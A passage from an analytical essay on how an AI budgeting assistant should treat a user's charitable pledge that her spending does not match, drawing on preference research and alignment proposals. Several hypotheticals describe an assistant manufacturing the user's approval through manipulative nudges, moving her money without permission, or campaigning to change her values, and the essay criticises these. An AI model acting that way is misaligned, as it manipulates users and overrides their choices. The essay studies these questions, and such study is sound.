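A system can follow someone's stated goals and still miss much of what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed. An AI then interviewed some of them about cases they hadn't considered, while the rest revised their descriptions by hand with similar guidance. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the one based on their original description. Those who revised by hand were split almost evenly. A vague pledge, such as one to be more generous, could leave out just as much as these first descriptions did.

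Some people also hold back wishes they don't like to admit. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) had 15 Bluesky users write instructions for their own feeds and use them over several weeks. Many found this liberating, although it took more effort than they were used to. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. A system that followed only this person's written goals would have kept showing them the conflict. Self-image can therefore lead people to leave out real preferences as well as declare false ones.

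Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce participants' wish to look good by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants had engaged with low-quality posts while saying they wanted high-quality ones. They thought their feeds were better and more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. However, people may prescribe things for others that they wouldn't enjoy themselves.

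In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) gave people sliders that reordered their X feeds according to values such as caring and tradition. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with their answers to a values questionnaire (0.39 on average). The new order of posts had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06). The sliders therefore seem to capture something that the usual ranking misses. The researchers tested whether people could recognise the feeds they had designed, but not whether those feeds made them better off.

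### Help with goals outside the feed

An assistant that helps someone pursue a goal is closer to Mara's case. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 working adults to set career goals in a conversation with an AI coach, after a written questionnaire, or with no help. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. People who used the coach reported clearly more progress than those who had no help, but not clearly more than those who used the questionnaire.

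People who talked to the coach felt more accountable than those who filled in the questionnaire, and people who felt more accountable made more progress. The coach didn't lead people to choose goals that felt more their own, and people whose goals did feel that way made no more progress. If Mara gave more after an assistant started asking about her pledge, she might just be responding to a new audience.

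Better goals don't necessarily bring more commitment either. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 543 people in which guidance and feedback from a chatbot improved the quality of people's goals and plans, but not their commitment or their intention to act. A chatbot could help Mara turn "be more generous" into "transfer $417 on payday" without making her more committed to doing it.

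## What should a system do when a pledge and conduct disagree?

Mara's budgeting assistant could move her money, remind her of the pledge, introduce her to charities or leave the subject alone. It has to choose before it knows why she pledged, and the best choice is different for each possible reason.

If Mara already holds the value, she needs help with self-control. The assistant could offer to transfer $417 on payday, before she can spend it, and warn her if she picks a penalty as weak as the ones John's savers chose. It should still leave the choice to her, because she may have a good reason to give less in a particular month.

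If she pledged for an audience, the assistant has no authority to enforce the pledge in private. Taking another $3,500 from her account would bring her nothing she wanted, because nobody would see it. The assistant also shouldn't help her mislead her colleagues, but it only has to decline to draft a post saying she gave 10%.

An aspiring donor needs chances to practise and the freedom to stop. The assistant might suggest small gifts to three charities and later show her what each did with the money, or put her in touch with someone who has given for years. A compulsory transfer would not give her this practice. She needs the freedom to stop because she is still finding out how much giving can matter to her, and it may matter less than she hoped.

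On the error reading, the assistant should simply ask whether she meant it.

### A decision with invented payoffs

The assistant can combine these recommendations by scoring how well off each action would leave Mara. Enforcing the pledge here means transferring the missing money without asking her. All the scores are invented.

| Action | Held value | Audience | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the pledge | 10 | −8 | −4 |
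| Support practice | 6 | −1 | 8 |
| Ignore the pledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After Mara's private renewal of the pledge and her course on giving, the learner assigned probabilities of 0.27 to a held value, 0.02 to a claim for an audience and 0.71 to an aspiration. Enforcing the pledge then has an expected score of 0.27 × 10 − 0.02 × 8 − 0.71 × 4, or about −0.3. Supporting practice has the highest expected score, about 7.3, and even ignoring the pledge scores slightly better than enforcing it.

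Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Enforcing now scores 6.8 and supporting practice 5.5, so enforcing wins narrowly. In general, it beats practice when

4h > 7u + 12a

where h, u and a are the probabilities of the held-value, audience and aspiration readings. If the only alternative to a held value is an audience, the assistant needs to be at least 64% sure that she holds the value. If the only alternative is an aspiration, it needs to be 75% sure.

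The narrow win also depends on how much a mistake would harm Mara. If the harm from enforcing a pledge she made for an audience were more than 21 instead of 8, following her practice would be the better choice even at 0.8. That could easily happen if the transfer made her miss her rent.

The assistant can often do better by asking first. Suppose it offers an automatic transfer and supports practice if she declines. She accepts with probability 0.7 if she holds the value, 0.1 if she pledged for an audience, and 0.3 if she is aspiring. Even if a transfer she accepts is worth no more to her than one imposed on her, this plan scores 7.3 at the second set of probabilities, compared with 6.8 for enforcing. At the first set it scores only 5.5, so the assistant should support practice without offering the transfer first.

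The least certain number in the table is the 8 for supporting practice when Mara is aspiring. Mara, who has to sit through the field reports, might rate it much lower now. The 8 is closer to what she would say if the practice worked and she came to care. Several proposals in alignment research rely on judgements of this kind.

### Extrapolating a better self

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". Applying the idea to one woman's budget extends it beyond its original purpose.

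The clause about the people we wish we were lets an extrapolation remove motives that better information might leave in place. Yudkowsky imagined a man named Fred who wants to kill someone and gives moral reasons for it, but is really moved by hatred. Fred hopes to become a person who wouldn't kill out of hatred. Knowing more facts might not change his mind, but an extrapolation that removed his hatred would.

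If Mara holds the value and disowns her habit of putting off the transfer, the extrapolation would remove the habit and she would give about $5,000. If she pledged for her colleagues' approval, the result would depend on whether she wishes she cared less about approval. She may be content to care about it, and then the extrapolated Mara might give $1,500 and look for a cheaper way to win their approval.

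The method works less well if she is aspiring. She wishes she were someone who cared about strangers, but she only partly knows what that person would be like, so her wish doesn't specify where the extrapolation should end. As with the earlier forecasts of her concern for strangers, the result would depend on the people she spent time with. Yudkowsky called this kind of unpredictability "spread" and wanted the system to be reluctant to act when it occurred, so the system would probably leave her alone.

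### Weighing the wish to be different

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, later sketched a way to combine a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function. The method starts with comparisons people make mentally, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", and weights each by its strength. Some of these comparisons are meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. One of his examples is the wish to be more generous, which could summarise Mara's pledge.

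In this scheme, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of ordinary preferences. Suppose Mara has $5,000 a year to spare and divides it between giving and spending on herself in proportion to how strongly she wants each. If the weights are 3 for giving and 7 for spending, she gives $1,500. A mild wish to be more generous might raise the weight on giving by half, to 4.5, and she would then give $1,957. A strong wish might triple it, and she would give $2,813. A wish would have to multiply the weight by 21 to get her to $4,500. So a mild wish doesn't override a strong desire, though a very strong wish could come close.

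The result usually lies between the pledge and the conduct, as it did when the learner averaged the two. This method is better because the strength of Mara's own wish determines the compromise, which a designer had to choose before. To measure that strength, Armstrong proposed asking short hypothetical questions that don't take people far from their ordinary state of mind, because a long conversation could create new preferences.

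He also treated identity preferences separately, since they seem more fragile than preferences about the world. Mara may want strangers to have malaria nets and may also want to be a generous person. If the assistant takes the money for the nets without asking her, the strangers get the nets, but she hasn't been generous. A system that recorded only her preference about the world would miss that loss.

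Armstrong suggested that identity preferences might need a different combination rule, such as one that stays close to the lowest score. Suppose Mara wants to be generous and financially independent. One plan scores 9 for generosity and 1 for independence, and another scores 4 for both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 10 to 8. Taking the lower score favours the second, 4 to 1, because a high score for one identity can't make up for a low score for the other.

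The scheme combines the preferences a person has at about one moment, and Armstrong acknowledged that it handles moral growth badly. A designer could build in a gradual shift towards less selfish values, but Armstrong thought this felt like cheating, since the designer would know the final values from the start. Callard makes a similar complaint about theories that find a new value already contained in the old ones. The scheme can record that Mara wants to care more, but it has no good way to represent her finding out what caring more would involve.

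### Asking what she pays attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values differently. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count as values only those criteria for making choices that aren't merely a means to something else. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

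To find such criteria, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when they choose. If someone offers a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects. If they can't answer, it asks about a time when they lived by the value or, failing that, about someone they admire for doing so. It then writes a card with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to. In a trial with 500 Americans on questions chosen to be divisive, including one about abortion, 97% ended up with a card and 89% felt well represented.

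Mara's interview would probably go differently under each reading. If she holds the value, she could say what she looks for when she gives, such as whether a clinic serves people who have nowhere else to go. If she pledged for an audience, she might have little to say beyond "10%". Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn what a value directs their attention to only by acting on it regularly, which makes it harder to claim a value one has never acted on. They expect this to protect against slogans and social pressure, but leave protection against determined deceivers to later work.

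An aspirant also has little experience of acting on the value, so the same safeguard could screen her out. The question about someone she admires might prevent this, because she could describe what an experienced donor notices. But the finished card would then list the donor's criteria as if they were Mara's. An assistant using it might treat her as ready to choose as the donor does, when she had only begun to see why anyone would choose that way.

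The method can represent moral progress. Participants compare two values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other in a given situation would have become wiser. A new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. Participants might agree that someone who stops asking "What can I comfortably spare?" and starts asking "What would this money do for someone else?" has become wiser. That would support Mara's aspiration, but it would be other people's judgment of a change she may not want to complete.

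*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. For individuals, it proposes "value-stewardship" agents, which would help people work out what they care about without replacing it with something easier to measure. If a user says she wants to live healthily, such an agent would ask whether she means enjoying physical activity or improving her blood tests. With Mara, it would ask what she hoped generosity would be like before treating $5,000 as a target. She might reply that she wants to be less anxious about money, and a strict monthly transfer could make her more anxious.

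Edelman and colleagues also want systems to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. They suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects a mistake or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. These tests are more informative than checking whether Mara's giving has gone up. But the approach is still mostly theoretical, and they list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

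### Judging by the later self

*Constructive Alignment*, which treats preferences as layered and changeable, contains the most explicit rule for change over time. Under its test of reflective endorsement, a system judges the whole course of events by the preferences a person has at the end. Her dissatisfaction with what happened, compared with other readily available courses, must stay below a set limit.

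Suppose the assistant supports Mara's practice for a year. The year passes the test if she ends it glad of the evenings she spent practising, but it may not if she wishes she had spent them with her friends. This test suits an aspirant better than the other proposals because it lets her judge the effort of acquiring a value after she has learned more about it. The news-article experiment asked people for a similar judgement, but only minutes after they finished reading.

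The verdict depends on when the system asks. In March, Mara may have done most of the dull reading without seeing any benefit. By December she may be enthusiastic, and five years later she may think it was a phase. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the test's result depends on the date and mentions judging over a longer window as an alternative.

### Can a system manufacture the approval it needs?

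A system that influences a person can also lead her to endorse that influence, which is a problem if its designers use her endorsement to judge the system. Mara's assistant might show her a photograph of a sick child every time she opens her accounts, praise each gift, and stop mentioning her friends' holiday plans. After a year she gives $5,000 and says she is grateful. An assistant built by a travel company might instead steer her towards beaches and treat the pledge as a youthful mistake. After a year she gives nothing and is also grateful, so both assistants pass the test of reflective endorsement.

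A smaller version of the problem appears in benign research. In tests with 30 people, the guided dialogues in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* made a model 9–12% more accurate at predicting their judgements. In one task, participants decided whether a character picking apples in a shared orchard was behaving respectfully. The dialogue suggested features to consider before participants gave the judgements used for scoring, so some of the gain may have come from the dialogue shaping the judgements it helped to predict.

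Armstrong came close to accepting the stronger version. He expected people to reject a machine's account of what they really want simply because a machine was imposing it. As one remedy, he suggested involving them in building the account. He also wondered whether, if the account were safe enough, the AI should subtly nudge people's preferences towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let people object and change the account. The reader's suggestion seems clearly better for a system that is supposed to serve Mara, because her objection might be correct.

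One option is for the system to use her earlier values as the standard. Micah Carroll and colleagues have studied what happens when preferences change and an AI can influence them. As *Constructive Alignment* summarises their framework, familiar training methods favour preferences from different moments in a person's life. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences shown in demonstrations, training on human ratings favours what people think afterwards, and engagement-driven recommenders favour what they want right now. The choice of method therefore determines which preferences count, often without anyone having decided that they should.

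Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that avoids choosing between these moments. It allows an action only if every set of preferences the person might have, before or after, rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Some invented scores show what the rule would do with Mara:

| Action | By her present values | By the values she would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
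| Support practice that she can stop | −1 | 8 |
| Campaign relentlessly to make her care | −6 | 20 |

A system would choose the campaign if it considered only her later values, and do nothing if it considered only her present ones. Adding the two columns doesn't help, because the campaign still scores higher, 14 to 7. The more thoroughly a system changes someone, the higher she may rate the result afterward, and that rating can outweigh her earlier one.

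The cautious rule rejects the campaign, but it also rejects practice, because practice is a loss of 1 to her present self. In Carroll's framework doing nothing always passes, so the rule is safe but will often recommend only inaction. It would have stopped Katsafanas from taking up running. Inaction isn't neutral either, because even if the assistant never mentions the pledge, advertisers, colleagues and other apps on Mara's phone will still change her values.

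### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* therefore allows influence but limits it. It compares the preferences someone is likely to have with the system to those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention or a human tutor. It limits both the gap between them at any time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

Suppose Mara's concern for strangers would stay at 1.5 without the assistant, and that practice raises it by 0.1 a month, to 2.5 after ten months. The gap between the two levels grows from 0.1 to 1.0, and the ten monthly gaps add up to 5.5. If the limit on the gap is 0.5, the assistant has to stop halfway. Slowing down wouldn't help her, because the limit as written restricts distance, although *Constructive Alignment* describes it as a limit on speed. The limit on the total is even odder for an aspirant, because a lasting success counts more against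 it than a passing enthusiasm does. If she stays at 2.5, the total grows by another 1.0 every month.

A different baseline would fix part of this. If the baseline is Mara meeting an experienced donor once a month, much of her progress would have happened anyway and wouldn't count against the assistant. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and a charity and a travel company would choose different ones. *Constructive Alignment* also grants that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

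How a system influences people matters as well as how much. *Constructive Alignment* requires that a system not make people's factual errors worse, so the assistant couldn't exaggerate how many lives a gift saves. It could still show Mara the photographs of sick children, which might all be genuine. Edelman's tests would also check whether she can say what her old priorities had overlooked, but a persuasive assistant can supply that explanation too. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to separate what people would have said for themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own method. They collected judgements of wisdom using stories that a language model had written to make each change look like a gain.

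Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not use Mara's preferences as the target at all. They argue that because preferences change and vary with context, an assistant should follow the standards that people would agree on for a good assistant. A good human bookkeeper might mention the pledge when preparing Mara's yearly accounts, but wouldn't move her money without permission or try to change her character. This standard rules out both the photographs and the travel company, whatever Mara says at the end of the year. It helps less with subtler questions, such as how often to mention the pledge, because good bookkeepers would disagree about them.

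Mara's pledge partly answers the objection. She signed it before the assistant had any influence on her, so it is evidence of how she wanted to change that the assistant can't have manufactured. If she later says she is glad to care more about strangers, her approval matches her pledge. The travel company's assistant has only her later approval to support its goal, and that approval contradicts her pledge. This difference favours the first assistant's goal, but it doesn't excuse its methods.

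The reply fails if Mara made the pledge under pressure or because an app suggested it. The pledge also shows only a direction and an amount of money, not how much of the rest of her life she was willing to change. A designer could strengthen the evidence by switching off the assistant's encouragement for a few months and having someone else ask Mara how she felt about the year. If her enthusiasm disappeared with the encouragement, the system had probably been producing it. If it lasted, that would be a better sign, although enthusiasm produced by thorough indoctrination can also last.

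### Past pledges and present instructions

Suppose that in June Mara tells her assistant to cancel the gift and put the money towards a holiday, but her pledge is still on file. An AI company has to decide which of a user's own statements its model should follow in such a case.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a chain of command sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. A new part of the Spec covers how memories and past conversations should inform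 a model's understanding of what people want. Under the Spec, models should also support people's ability to choose and act for themselves.

On the most natural reading, the stored pledge is context and "cancel the gift" is an instruction. The model should therefore cancel it, perhaps after mentioning the pledge once in case Mara has forgotten. OpenAI's earlier post *Our approach to the Model Spec* supports this by arguing that if models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making very broad moral judgments. A model that held Mara to her pledge because giving is admirable would be making the same kind of judgment on a small scale.

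The Spec's values don't settle every version of the case. Respecting her agency could mean obeying her today or protecting the plan she made when she was calmer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Edelman and colleagues, writing about earlier guidance of this kind, similarly criticized plain-text principles for not specifying how they fit together.

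If an assistant always followed the latest instruction, people also couldn't use it to bind themselves. Tom's deposit works only if his friend keeps the $5 when Tom asks for it back on Monday. If Mara tells her assistant in January, "Don't let me cancel on payday, even if I ask", then letting her cancel on payday in June defeats the purpose of that instruction. A past decision can reasonably outweigh a present one when the person explicitly asked for that, understood what it would cover and set a date for it to end. An ordinary pledge to give, like Mara's, meets none of these conditions for the assistant, because it doesn't ask the assistant to resist a later change of mind.

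If she does want protection, delaying a cancellation may be better than refusing it. Suppose a gift takes an effort of 6 on the day the money leaves and brings her a benefit of 10 later. Like Tom, she counts anything in the future at half its value. On payday she compares a benefit of 5 with an effort of 6, so she cancels. If a cancellation takes effect only from the following month, both the benefit and the effort are in the future, so she compares 5 with 3 and leaves the gift in place. If she has really changed her mind and now puts the benefit at 4, she compares 2 with 3 and cancels.

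The delay therefore stops her from acting on an impulse but still lets her act on a change of mind, at the cost of one more gift. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as a lost job. It is acceptable only if she agreed to it beforehand, because otherwise the assistant is withholding her money.

Such instructions should also expire. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed research. His field moved on to preprints and company reports, but the tool went on leaving them out for months. No error message alerted him, and he noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers he had missed. A system that filed Mara's pledge as a permanent rule could likewise go on budgeting for cheaper flats and shorter holidays, without her noticing, years after she had stopped caring about the pledge. Asking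 her once a year whether it still stands would prevent this and give the system new evidence about her values.

### Who may release her?

The person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it, but Mara's pledge has no obvious recipient. Giving What We Can describes its pledge as a commitment to oneself, which suggests that Mara can release herself. A person can still take a promise to herself seriously by refusing to drop it on a whim and by asking whether her reasons for making it still hold. Thomas Hobbes therefore seems too hasty in treating such commitments as empty when he writes in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

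The people her money would have helped can't release her from the pledge, because they don't know about it. The organisation can take her name off its list, but this only ends its record of the promise. If her colleagues think better of her because of the pledge, or signed it themselves because she had, she owes them the truth about whether she is keeping it, though they can't demand that she go on paying.

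Mara made no promise to the assistant, so it can neither release her from her pledge nor hold her to it. But it can help her find out whether anyone else is relying on the pledge. Suppose she told a particular clinic to expect $5,000, and the clinic hired a nurse as a result. She has then made an ordinary promise to the clinic in addition to her general pledge, and only the clinic can release her from that promise. If she asks the assistant to cancel the payment, it should point this out and offer to draft a letter to the clinic before cancelling.
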